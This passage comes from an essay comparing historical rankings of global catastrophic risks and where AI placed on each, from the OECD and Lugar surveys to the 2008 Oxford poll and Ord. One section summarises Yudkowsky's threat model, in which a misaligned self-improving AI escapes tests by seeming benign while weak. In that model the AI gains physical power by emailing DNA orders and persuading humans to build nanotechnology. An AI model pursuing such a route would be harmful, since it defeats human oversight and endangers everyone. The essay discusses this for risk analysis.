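| Natural disasters | Asteroid impact; gamma-ray burst; collapse of the vacuum; rogue black holes; giant solar flares; reversal of the Earth's magnetic field; huge lava eruptions; global epidemics |
| Human-triggered disasters | Global warming; ecosystem collapse; biotech disaster; particle accelerator mishap; nanotechnology disaster; environmental toxins |
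| Willful self-destruction | Global war; robots take over; mass insanity |
| A greater force directed against us | Alien invasion; divine intervention; someone wakes up and realizes it was all a dream |

Robots come sixteenth on the magazine's list, but that position means as little as computers' eighteenth place in Leslie's catalogue. The list starts with natural disasters, so a collapse of empty space comes third and nuclear war fifteenth, although the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the magazine that such a collapse was not very likely.

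The entry on robots is the most dismissive of those on man-made dangers. Powell and Martindale begin by noting that films and comics had promised a robot takeover for decades, but there were still no smart robots. They then report Moravec's prediction that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and that people would eventually merge with them. Marvin Minsky, an AI expert at MIT, expected people to copy their brains into mechanical bodies. Powell and Martindale leave the reader to decide whether that would be the end of humanity or its next stage. They also recall the excitement over virtual reality around 1989, which faded once people tried the clumsy early machines.

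Like Leslie, *Discover* mostly described people choosing to be replaced, which fits the heading "willful self-destruction" better than a rebellion would. It had no entry for a badly programmed machine that nobody wanted, a danger Bostrom ranked fourth two years later.

The agreement between the two lists means less because Moravec had a part in both. Joy and Bostrom also drew on him, so robots appeared in several places partly because writers consulted the same man. *Discover* also drew on Leslie's account of biological weapons aimed at one ethnic group and Joy's account of nanomachines as weapons, but left out Joy's fear of robots.

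About ten years later, the magazine revisited its list in *30 Ways the World Could End* and observed that fears of doomsday go in and out of fashion. Nuclear war was the main fear of the 1980s and asteroids of the 1990s. After the attacks of 2001, people worried about a terrorist's germ weapon, and by about 2010 they worried about plague, which films presented as zombies. AI did not appear in this history. The evidence was mostly songs and films, so it is a better guide to popular culture than to anyone's calculations of risk.

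### Four international lists

Officials and economists had different jobs to do. Four of their lists show how much the answer depended on what they were asked.

Officials from 19 government bodies, seven companies and three international organisations oversaw *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), a report by the OECD, an organisation of 30 mostly rich countries. In May 2004 the Copenhagen Consensus, a project directed by the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg, asked eight economists how to spend money on the world's problems. That December, the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004) presented the conclusions of 16 eminent people whom Secretary-General Kofi Annan had asked to assess threats to peace. The World Economic Forum, which holds a yearly meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, had also begun to publish reports on global risks. *Study: Bird flu biggest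 current worry* (Associated Press, 2006) described the Forum's 2006 report.

| List | Test | Main items | Order | AI or robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2003 | Harm to systems that society depends on | Natural disasters; technological accidents; infectious diseases; terrorism; food safety | None | Robotics, as a promising technology |
| Copenhagen Consensus, 2004 | Benefits of a proposal compared with its costs | Ten challenges, including disease, hunger, trade, climate and civil war | 17 proposals ranked; HIV/AIDS first | Absent |
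| United Nations, 2004 | Mass death or damaged life chances, together with harm to states | Poverty, disease and environmental damage; war between states; war within them; weapons of mass destruction; terrorism; organised crime | None | Absent from all six groups |
| World Economic Forum, 2006 | Likelihood and severity | Influenza pandemic; terrorism; oil price shock; climate change | Bird flu first | Absent from the four main scenarios |

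The UN's definition did not exclude AI, since a hostile superintelligence would kill people or ruin their prospects, and would undermine states. The panel also looked "decades ahead", which is when Posner expected intelligent robots, but it had more pressing things to consider. By its figures, hunger killed 14 million people a year, enough for a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard. Hunger is not one of Bostrom's eleven bangs because he was looking for events that might end the species, whereas the panel included harm that was already under way.

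The panel also needed governments to agree. It observed that wealth, power and geography affect what people see as the gravest threat, and that some governments would not accept AIDS or poverty as a security issue. Without "mutual recognition of threats", it argued, countries would not protect one another. Because its list was meant for 191 member states, the panel had to include the main worries of both rich and poor ones, and had little reason to include a danger that hardly any government had raised.

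The World Economic Forum considered only the near future. In January 2006 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had recently reached Europe from Asia, and health authorities feared that it might mutate, spread easily between people and kill millions. According to the Associated Press, the Forum's report rated terrorist attacks and a larger oil shock as just as dangerous as bird flu but less likely in the coming year. Hardly anyone expected superintelligence within a year, so a ranking like this would have put AI near the bottom, however bad the outcome. The World Bank's *Global risks in 2006* names the four scenarios that the Forum modelled and mentions that the Forum had also opened a prediction market, where people trade on whether events will happen.

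In the same year, the Forum's own magazine published Bostrom's essay, in which he asked about self-improving computers, so ignorance of the idea is not a good explanation for the Forum's silence.

### Computers that fail

The OECD came closest to discussing the danger of intelligent machines. It named biotechnology, robotics, nanotechnology and the transplanting of animal organs into people as the most promising technologies of the new century, but warned that new technologies are often self-replicating, may spread easily and may have unpredictable long-term effects. Citing Joy's essay, it added that, according to some "controversial analyses", many of them could do irreversible harm and be almost impossible to control.

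The OECD had read Joy by 2003 and devoted one cautious sentence to him. It did not say what a robot might do, and none of its five groups of risks centred on the technologies he feared. Its detailed case studies covered floods, nuclear accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety.

This choice partly conflicted with the OECD's own advice that governments rely less on historical records, because the population, the climate and technology were all changing. All five of its groups had recent examples, such as the September 11 attacks, AIDS, mad cow disease and the ice storms in Canada. The choice was practical, because a government can use past cases to plan hospitals and flood defences, but it meant that a danger with no past cases could appear only as a general warning about new technology.

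Computers did get serious attention as equipment that might break down. The OECD noted that connected networks become more vulnerable to a fault or a virus if they all run the same software. It used the millennium bug, which Leslie had also cited, to show how a seemingly harmless decision about dates could cause trouble many years later. It also drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's studies of accidents in complex systems such as nuclear plants. His argument, which doesn't depend on the system being intelligent, is that accidents often happen when two or more faults coincide. The designers may have foreseen each fault separately but not the combination, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the size of the system.

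The World Economic Forum treated computers in the same way. The core risks in its 2007 report, as reproduced by Insurance Times, include 16 environmental, geopolitical and societal dangers but only two technological ones, the breakdown of critical information infrastructure and the risks of nanotechnology. The list therefore includes Leslie's worry about information systems but not his worry about the replacement of humans.

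The Forum included nanotechnology even though its dangers were still uncertain. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology risks assessed by the World Economic Forum* (2008) reports that nanotechnology was again a core risk in 2008, though it ranked well below most others for both severity and likelihood. Its inclusion did not mean that the more than 100 business leaders, scientists and other specialists who contributed were very worried about it. It is also unclear whether they had grey goo in mind, since "nanotechnology" also covers ordinary products made with very small particles.

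### Why climate change came both first and last

David King, the British government's chief scientific adviser, said in 2004 that climate change was a more serious threat than terrorism. A few months later, the economists in Copenhagen put three proposals to limit climate change at the bottom of their list. Both judgements can be right, because King was comparing dangers and the economists were comparing ways to spend money.

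The eight economists considered how governments could do the most good, especially in developing countries, with an extra $50 billion. Specialists wrote papers on ten challenges chosen from a wider set that the United Nations had identified. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Setting global priorities*, these papers contained 38 proposals. The economists dropped 21 because they lacked enough detail to evaluate. Each economist ranked the remaining 17, and the panel took each proposal's median ranking.

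| Place | Proposal | Cost, where the panel gave one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of HIV/AIDS | $27 billion |
| 2 | Vitamins and minerals for malnourished people | $12 billion |
| 3 | Freer trade | Modest adjustment costs |
| 4 | Control of malaria | $13 billion |
| 5 | New agricultural technologies | |
| 6–8 | Three proposals on water and sanitation | |
| 9 | Making it cheaper to start a business | |
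| 10 | Fewer barriers to migration for skilled workers | |
| 11–12 | Two further proposals on child nutrition and birth weight | |
| 13 | Basic health services | |
| 14 | Guest worker programmes | |
| 15–17 | A carbon tax, the Kyoto Protocol and a second type of carbon tax | |

The HIV/AIDS programme would have prevented nearly 30 million infections by 2010, at about $900 each. Together with the programmes for malnutrition and malaria, it would have cost $52 billion, slightly more than the whole budget, leaving no money for the proposals further down the list.

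The economists agreed that governments had to address warming, but expected these three policies to cost more than they were worth because they would cut emissions too abruptly. They were interested in a carbon tax that started much lower and rose gradually, but did not rank it because nobody had presented it in detail. They also wanted more money for research into cheaper ways of reducing emissions. "Climate change came last" was therefore a misleading summary, although the Copenhagen Consensus did rate the three proposals as bad.

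The economist Jeffrey Sachs made a broader criticism in *Seeking a global solution*, calling the project's approach flawed and arguing that its headline conclusions do not withstand close scrutiny. The panel conceded that cost-benefit analysis has difficulties in principle as well as in practice, but considered it indispensable.

Civil war is a better guide than climate to how the panel would have treated AI. The economists thought the costs of civil wars were enormous, even larger than most people assumed, and a reliable way to prevent them would have ranked very high. But they doubted that the proposals would work, so they left civil war out of the ranking. AI would have faced the same difficulty, because in 2004 nobody could have told the panel how much protection against a superintelligence $10 billion would buy. Parson raised the same problem with Posner's method.

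### How nuclear terrorism came to lead in Washington

American security experts worried most about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its weapons sites lacked basic defences and had badly paid guards. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar wrote a law under which the United States paid to secure and destroy the weapons. By 2005 the programme had helped eliminate 6,624 nuclear warheads. The attacks of September 2001 showed that a terrorist group was willing to kill thousands of people at once, and investigators exposed a black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan.

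In his book *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged that a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not if policy did not change.

Lugar, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, sent 132 questionnaires to other specialists in late 2004 and early 2005 for *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), and received 85 back. The respondents included Allison, Nunn, General Norman Schwarzkopf and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had signed the 1955 declaration by Russell and Einstein. Lugar published the respondents' names but did not attribute their answers. He did not survey serving administration officials, and respondents could skip any question.

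He asked for the probability of four kinds of attack. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world, by terrorists or a government. The other three covered only attacks by terrorists: a major biological attack and a major chemical attack, each with numerous deaths, and a "dirty bomb" that spreads radioactive material over a large part of a city.

| Attack | Five years: average | Five years: median | Ten years: average | Ten years: median |
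|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% | 10% | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | 19.7% | 10% | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% | 15% |
| Dirty bomb | 27.1% | 25% | 39.8% | 40% |

Nuclear terrorism ranked first even though experts considered a dirty bomb considerably more likely and a biological attack about as likely. It ranked first because one nuclear bomb could kill so many people, and because 79% of respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to be responsible for a nuclear attack.

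For three of the four attacks, the average ten-year estimate is well above the median because a few people gave very high answers. Four respondents considered a nuclear attack within ten years certain, and one put the chance at zero. Extreme answers affect the median less, so the median of 20% probably summarizes the group's opinion better than the average of 29.2% that later writers often quote.

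Lugar's figures do not support his statement that the danger was "increasing over time". If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over five years becomes 19% (1 − 0.9²) over ten, and an average of 16.4% becomes about 30%. The experts' ten-year answers for a nuclear attack were 20% and 29.2%, almost exactly what a constant risk would give.

He also estimated the chance of at least one attack of any kind at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. He rightly warned that nobody can calculate this by simply combining the four answers, since the attacks are not independent. A group that can obtain one such weapon may be able to obtain another. Even so, his totals are close to what that calculation gives for the medians:

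- over five years, 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75) = 48%;
- over ten years, 1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67%.

If the dangers tend to occur together, the true totals are lower, possibly as low as the figures for the dirty bomb alone (25% over five years and 40% over ten).

The results also depend on whom Lugar asked. He invited people whose opinions he valued and did not present the survey as a scientific poll of the profession. When he asked for the top priority in stopping the spread of these weapons, 27 of the 85 named his own programme or one of its aims. Nearly four-fifths said their country spent too little on the problem, and nobody said it spent too much. The respondents were well informed, but most had made careers of this danger, and specialists in another danger, such as asteroids, could be expected to answer similarly about their own.

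The survey covered only weapons of mass destruction, so we can't infer from AI's absence how these experts would have ranked it. In one question, respondents named underrated risks, but only within the same field. The most common answer, from nine people, was terrorist use of chemical or biological weapons. One respondent expected advances in biology to make such weapons too easy to create, which was also Rees's main fear.

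Lugar called the combination of terrorism and these weapons an "existential threat" to the United States and other nations. He used "existential" more loosely than Bostrom did, since a bomb in one city would not end the human race. A senator responsible for national security still had good reason to put this danger first.

Later writers did not always repeat the survey's questions accurately. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL, 2024) collected passages that cite the survey. One, from a 2005 paper on the costs of defence, presents the 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States, although the survey's question was about an attack "somewhere in the world". In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras reviewed the survey alongside other estimates of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism and found that such estimates differ widely.

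In Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (December 2009), one of the respondents called the forecasts for the first five years, then nearly over, pessimistic. More than 78% of respondents had expected one or two more countries to acquire nuclear weapons in that time. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, so they were right if they had not already counted it as a nuclear power.

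By 2015 nobody had carried out a nuclear attack, and terrorists had not managed a major biological attack or contaminated a large part of a city with a dirty bomb. This does little to discredit the survey, because if its medians were correct and the three dangers were independent, there was a 38% chance that none would happen in ten years. The outcome counts somewhat more against Allison, who had put the chance of a single kind of attack above 50%, but he had assumed that policy would stay the same.

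## How much did AI's place depend on the criterion used?

AI's place depended heavily on the criterion. At a conference in Oxford in July 2008, participants' answers put AI seventh of eight dangers for killing at least a million people, but joint first for killing everyone. The early lists also used different criteria, so AI could be near the top of one and absent from another even where there was no disagreement about the facts.

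### Six criteria

Ranking dangers by probability often gives a different order from ranking them by damage, and the order also changes with the kind of damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic describe two business surveys. In 2005 the reinsurance company Swiss Re asked executives which risks to their companies' finances concerned them most. They put computer-related risk first, natural disasters seventh and terrorism tenth. By computer-related risk they presumably meant failures and break-ins, not superintelligence. In the World Economic Forum's 2007 report, which covered the next ten years, the worst dangers by financial cost were a collapse in asset prices and a retreat from globalisation, while the worst by number of deaths were pandemics, disease in developing countries and war.

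Probability of extinction and number of deaths are different criteria. In 2008 a disaster that killed 90% of humanity would have left more than 600 million survivors, probably enough to start again. A list of only extinction risks therefore leaves out most familiar catastrophes.

The time horizon matters most for technologies that nobody has built. In an interview with Patterson (2008) for *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, shortly before the Oxford conference, Bostrom ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic collapse high among the dangers of the near and medium term, and named nanotechnology and superintelligent machines separately. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, Rees similarly expected to face misuse of biology within ten to twenty years, but mentioned superintelligence only when discussing the later decades of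 the century, about which he advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar".

Some people rank only dangers whose frequency they can measure, a criterion that includes asteroid impacts but excludes AI. Bostrom and Cirkovic call such a restriction "misplaced scientism" because it would leave out many of the largest risks, though they admit that their own selection leans towards smaller and better-studied ones.

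The last criterion is whether action can reduce the danger. Bostrom and Cirkovic accept that researchers may reasonably choose a less important problem if they are more likely to solve it. NASA, for example, was already funding a search for large asteroids. If astronomers found none on a collision course, the search alone would considerably lower the estimated risk. Nobody could offer a comparable programme for lowering the estimated risk from AI.

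| List | Main criterion | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Cause, and whether people already recognised the danger | None for single dangers |
| *Discover*, 2000 | Cause | None |
| Joy, 2000 | Whether a technology can copy itself and requires only knowledge | To about 2030 |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Probability of ending intelligent life on Earth | None |
| Rees, 2003 | Chance of a severe setback to civilisation | To 2100 |
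| OECD, 2003 | Harm to systems that society depends on | Coming decades |
| Posner, 2004 | Probability times loss, compared with the cost of prevention | Usually one year at a time |
| Copenhagen Consensus, 2004 | Benefits of a proposal compared with its costs | None |
| United Nations, 2004 | Mass death or damaged lives, and harm to states | Present and coming decades |
| The Guardian, 2005 | Chance and severity, scored separately | 70 years |
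| Lugar, 2005 | Probability of an attack | Five and ten years |
| World Economic Forum, 2006 | Likelihood and severity | The coming year |

AI did best on Bostrom's list and the Guardian's, whose authors looked far ahead and did not require a record of past disasters. It did badly where the authors looked only a year ahead or needed a proposal that governments could pay for. But the authors also differed in what they had read and whom they had consulted, so comparing the lists cannot isolate the criterion's effect. The Oxford poll comes closer, because the same people answered several questions about each danger.

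### The Oxford poll of July 2008

The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, held its Global Catastrophic Risk Conference on 17–20 July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of the participants, who gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The table gives the median answers, with each danger's rank in brackets.

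| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% (5th) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 5% (joint 1st) |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% (7th) | 5% (joint 5th) | 5% (joint 1st) |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% (1st) | 30% (1st) | 4% (3rd) |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 2% (4th) |
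| All nuclear wars | 30% (joint 3rd) | 10% (joint 2nd) | 1% (5th) |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% (8th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.5% (6th) |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% (2nd) | 5% (joint 5th) | 0.05% (7th) |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% (6th) | 1% (joint 7th) | 0.03% (8th) |
| Overall risk of extinction | | | 19% |

AI rises from seventh to joint first in the table when the criterion changes from a million deaths to extinction, while natural pandemics fall from second to seventh. Nuclear terrorism, which Lugar's security experts considered urgent, ranks last for extinction. A respondent could, without contradiction, expect a natural pandemic to kill a million people and think AI is a hundred times more likely than such a pandemic to kill everyone.

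Posner's criterion, probability times loss, gives another order. Counting each disaster at the bottom of its range (1 million deaths, 1 billion deaths, or the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008) gives a rough minimum for expected deaths by 2100. All wars come first with about 529 million, followed by nanotechnology weapons with 385 million. AI is third with about 335 million, nearly all from the 5% chance that it causes human extinction, ahead of engineered pandemics with 214 million. If the loss also includes future generations, as Bostrom thought it should, extinction outweighs everything else and AI is joint first again.

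The ranking for extinction resembles Bostrom's 2002 list, with nanotechnology weapons at the top and AI close by, though nuclear war fell from second place to fifth. The resemblance is only weak confirmation, because Bostrom organised the conference and many participants probably knew his work.

The wording also affects the ranks. The questions on war, nuclear terrorism and AI each cover total deaths over the whole period, whereas those on pandemics cover only the single biggest outbreak. "All wars" includes nuclear wars, and possibly wars fought with nanotechnology weapons. The 60% for a natural pandemic is puzzling, since HIV/AIDS was already killing nearly 3 million people a year, by Bostrom and Cirkovic's figures. Most respondents must have been thinking of a new disease. COVID-19 has since killed more than a million people, but because its origin is disputed, it is uncertain whether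 it counts as natural.

AI came joint first among eight dangers that the organisers had chosen. The list did not include climate change, which several respondents added themselves, along with a totalitarian world government and shortages of resources. Others named asteroids and physics experiments.

### What the equal medians suggest

For AI, the median was 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction. This suggests respondents thought a superintelligence capable of killing a billion people would probably go on to kill everyone. Bostrom and Cirkovic similarly write that with superintelligence people may be "either completely safe or altogether doomed". Wars and plagues vary in size and most are small, so the median for a natural pandemic was a hundred times lower for extinction than for a billion deaths. Respondents also thought a smaller AI disaster was possible, since their median for a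 million deaths was 10%.

However, dividing one median by another does not give the typical respondent's view. Suppose three people answer as follows.

| Respondent | AI kills at least 1 billion | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.1% |
| B | 5% | 5% |
| C | 50% | 10% |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** |

Only B thinks that a disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. A puts the chance of that at one in ten, and C at one in five. The real answers could have had a similar pattern, so the equal medians suggest, but don't prove, that most respondents expected such a disaster to kill everyone.

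Adding medians is no safer, because the sum can differ from the median of people's totals. If one person gives AI 0% and nanotechnology 10%, a second gives each 1%, and a third gives AI 10% and nanotechnology 0%, the median for each danger is 1%, and the two medians add up to 2%. The three people's totals are 10%, 2% and 10%, with a median of 10%. In the Oxford poll, the extinction medians add up to about 16.6% once nuclear wars are left out to avoid counting them twice, while the overall median was 19%. The difference might come from dangers missing from the list or from the arithmetic of medians. Dividing AI's median of 5% by 19% therefore doesn't give its share of the total risk.

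### AI in the 2008 volume

Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* appeared in the same year. The last 13 of its 22 chapters group risks into those from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. The editors used these groups "for convenience only", pointing out that earthquake damage depends on how people build and that nuclear fallout depends on the wind. AI has one chapter, under unintended consequences, alongside climate change, pandemics and particle colliders. Nanotechnology is under hostile acts.

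The editors did not rank the dangers, but their judgement of AI depended on the time horizon. They wrote that AI was neither an ongoing nor an imminent risk, and that its seriousness was more controversial than that of pandemics. However, they thought that in the long term, machines more intelligent than humans might be "the main challenge" for humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the chapter on AI, worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His chapter begins with people's habit of imagining machines as human. In an experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, subjects said that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories about him, they described him as in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group did much the same, though less strongly, with a superintelligent computer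 called Uncomp. Yudkowsky concluded that people cannot predict a machine's behaviour by asking what they would do in its place. He argued that the range of possible minds is so wide that two AIs might differ more from each other than a human does from a petunia.

Great ability therefore does not show what goals a machine will have. Yudkowsky called assuming that it does the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one. The same objection applies to predictions that a powerful machine will cure cancer or hate humanity. Its builders have to give it suitable goals, and Yudkowsky thought they could fail in two ways.

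In a "philosophical failure", they choose the wrong goal. His example is somebody who programs a machine to introduce communism because they expect communism to make people happy. If they are wrong, the machine will introduce it anyway, because they made communism its goal instead of happiness.

In a "technical failure", the program does not do what its builders intended. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to recognise camouflaged tanks. They had taken all their photographs of tanks on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. He admitted that the story might be a legend. Similarly, a machine that learned to value human smiles might behave well while it was weak, and later fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Tests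 on the weak machine would not reveal the mistake.

A machine that improves its own program may become better at making improvements. Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Let k be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. A tiny difference in k can separate slow progress from explosive growth. If k is 0.9994, one improvement produces a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667, and the process dies out. If k is 1.0006, each round is slightly bigger than the last, and the process keeps growing until something stops it. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 for neutrons, and its activity doubled every two minutes.

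The comparison shows how a sudden jump could happen, but it is little evidence that one will. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium and graphite would bring k to 1, whereas nobody could measure k for AI, and it might fall as the easy improvements run out. Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect a jump, such as the large effect that fairly modest changes in the brain had in human evolution. He also defended assuming a jump as a precaution for designers, since a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. That is sensible engineering advice, but using the same assumption to rank dangers would move AI up the list without any new evidence of how probable the danger is.

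He then had to explain how a program could affect the physical world. In his example, it orders DNA from a laboratory by email, persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins, and uses them to build molecular nanotechnology within about a week. He presented this as one route he could think of, and thought a superintelligence might find another. Like Bostrom in 2002, he relied on nanotechnology to make the danger from AI concrete.

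If the first such machine could overpower everyone, its builders would have to get its goals right on the first attempt. Yudkowsky thought this made the problem technically very hard but politically easier, because one careful team might solve it without every government's agreement. Like Bostrom, he preferred that safe AI come before advanced nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky gave no probability of extinction. He said that AI has no statistics like those for asteroid strikes and no precise theory like the one physicists use for colliders, but considered this a reason to worry more. Ignorance alone does not justify more worry, because the risk could be lower than people fear as well as higher. His case for giving AI priority rests on how bad the outcome would be and on the work researchers could do beforehand.

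### How far can anyone trust such numbers?

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take their results "with a grain of salt". They did not say how many people answered. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a question blank because they thought the chance was zero. If so, the true median for that danger would be lower.

The respondents had also chosen to attend a conference on catastrophe. The speakers included Yudkowsky on AI and Chris Phoenix and Michael Treder on nanotechnology weapons. According to Reason's *The End of Humanity*, the speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism acknowledged that neither would cause extinction, whereas AI and nanotechnology could. The poll's extinction column closely matches that division. The speakers may have persuaded the audience, or both may already have held the same view. Either way, the answers do not represent scientists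 in general.

Sandberg and Bostrom named two biases in particular. The "availability heuristic" leads people to judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind, as they might after several days of talks on the subject. "Unpacking bias" makes a danger seem more likely when its parts are spelled out. The poll had separate questions on nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents, and on natural and engineered pandemics, but only one on AI. Separate questions about badly programmed AI and misused AI might have produced a higher total.

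*Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2013) found that no existing estimate of human extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected published estimates for 13 kinds of danger. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

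They rated ten methods informally. The table gives their ratings for the methods behind the early figures and for two that they considered better.

| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract argument | The doomsday argument | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| One person's judgement | Rees's 50% | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
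| Opinion survey | The Oxford poll | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured questioning of experts | The Delphi technique | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Bayesian network | None yet for existential risk | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

In the Delphi technique, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how events influence one another, with a probability for each link. Both take more time and skill than a conference questionnaire, which helps explain why researchers seldom used them.

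Averaging many opinions works well only if people judge independently and each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Beard and colleagues doubt that conference participants are independent, especially in a small field where many know each other. It is also hard to show that anyone's judgement about AI is better than chance, because nobody can check it against earlier cases.

Questioning experts more closely can change what they say. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first they rejected the idea. He asked for a fundamental reason it could not happen, and then what such a disease would have to be like. In the end only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. A survey that omits blank answers might have missed these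 experts' views.

Dangers with a past record can be almost as hard to quantify as those without one. Two groups of scientists used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. A short record can also mislead. If an asteroid of a certain size strikes with a probability of 0.4% a year, a century of observations has a 67% chance of including no strike. So AI's lack of a measurable frequency sets it apart from asteroids more clearly than from engineered disease.

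In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review. He stressed that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so their probability can't be calculated from past events. He also argued that more rigorous methods are harder to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted this but thought researchers could easily improve on both counts. Some of the remedies they had proposed take very little effort, such as explaining one's reasoning and stating its uncertainty.

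Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to give AI something like a measurable frequency by comparing it with other events. One comparison is with the emergence of species much more intelligent than those around them, and others use the risk of disaster per invention. Dozens or even hundreds of comparisons are possible, so he reported the lowest and highest results along with weighted averages. He chose some of the weights by intuition, so the estimate still depends on judgement about which past events resemble AI.

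## What have experts said when asked to compare AI with other dangers since 2015?

Since 2020, experts and forecasters comparing dangers have usually ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. They have agreed less about what might cause a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause such a disaster. In 2026 the typical expert on a newer panel attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a disaster to AI if the technology advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly.

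### Two lists from specialists

The Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* in February 2015. Its main authors were the foundation's Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They looked for dangers with "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. This is close to Bostrom's concept of existential risk, but it excludes a peaceful world that merely stops advancing. Pamlin and Armstrong believed they had made the first list of its kind, but Bostrom's 2002 list seems to contradict this.

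They searched the academic literature, compared the results with the priorities of leading organisations, and dropped any danger that people could do nothing about, such as a nearby gamma-ray burst. They then held one workshop with risk experts in Oxford and another with financial experts in London. The participants kept every remaining danger and added the collapse of the world's economic and political system.

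Pamlin and Armstrong put AI among the "emerging" risks, with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and unknown consequences. They thought extremely intelligent machines were unusual because they were more likely to cause extinction than a smaller disaster, which fits the answers at Oxford in 2008. They also thought such a machine could deal with most of the other dangers on the list.

Pamlin and Armstrong's probabilities covered 100 years, or 200 for extreme climate change. They collected existing estimates and called the results placeholders. The figures for infinite impact ranged from 0.00003% for one danger to 0–10% for another, and some dangers had no figure. These figures can't be used to rank the dangers, because one with a range of 0–10% could be the most or least likely on the list. The order of the list isn't a ranking either, because Pamlin and Armstrong grouped the dangers by kind.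 *Not nice ways to go* (2015), a Geological Society column, lists the same dangers, starting with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. AI is tenth, with the description "Terminator & co."

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had contributed to the 2015 report, estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe in the following hundred years. He defined such a catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Hadshar's comparison of forecasts, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists Ord's figure for AI as 10% and his total for all dangers as one in six. Ord therefore thought AI more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than all the other dangers combined. Like Rees's 50%, these figures were one person's judgement.

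### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, where they exchanged arguments and wrote down their reasons. Because the institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, it also asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who did it best, a method called reciprocal scoring.

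Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000, which counted as extinction. The questions on disease were in a later, separate survey because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Hadshar's comparison has no separate figure for climate change. The table compares the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's.

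| Danger | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: over 10% of humanity dead, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
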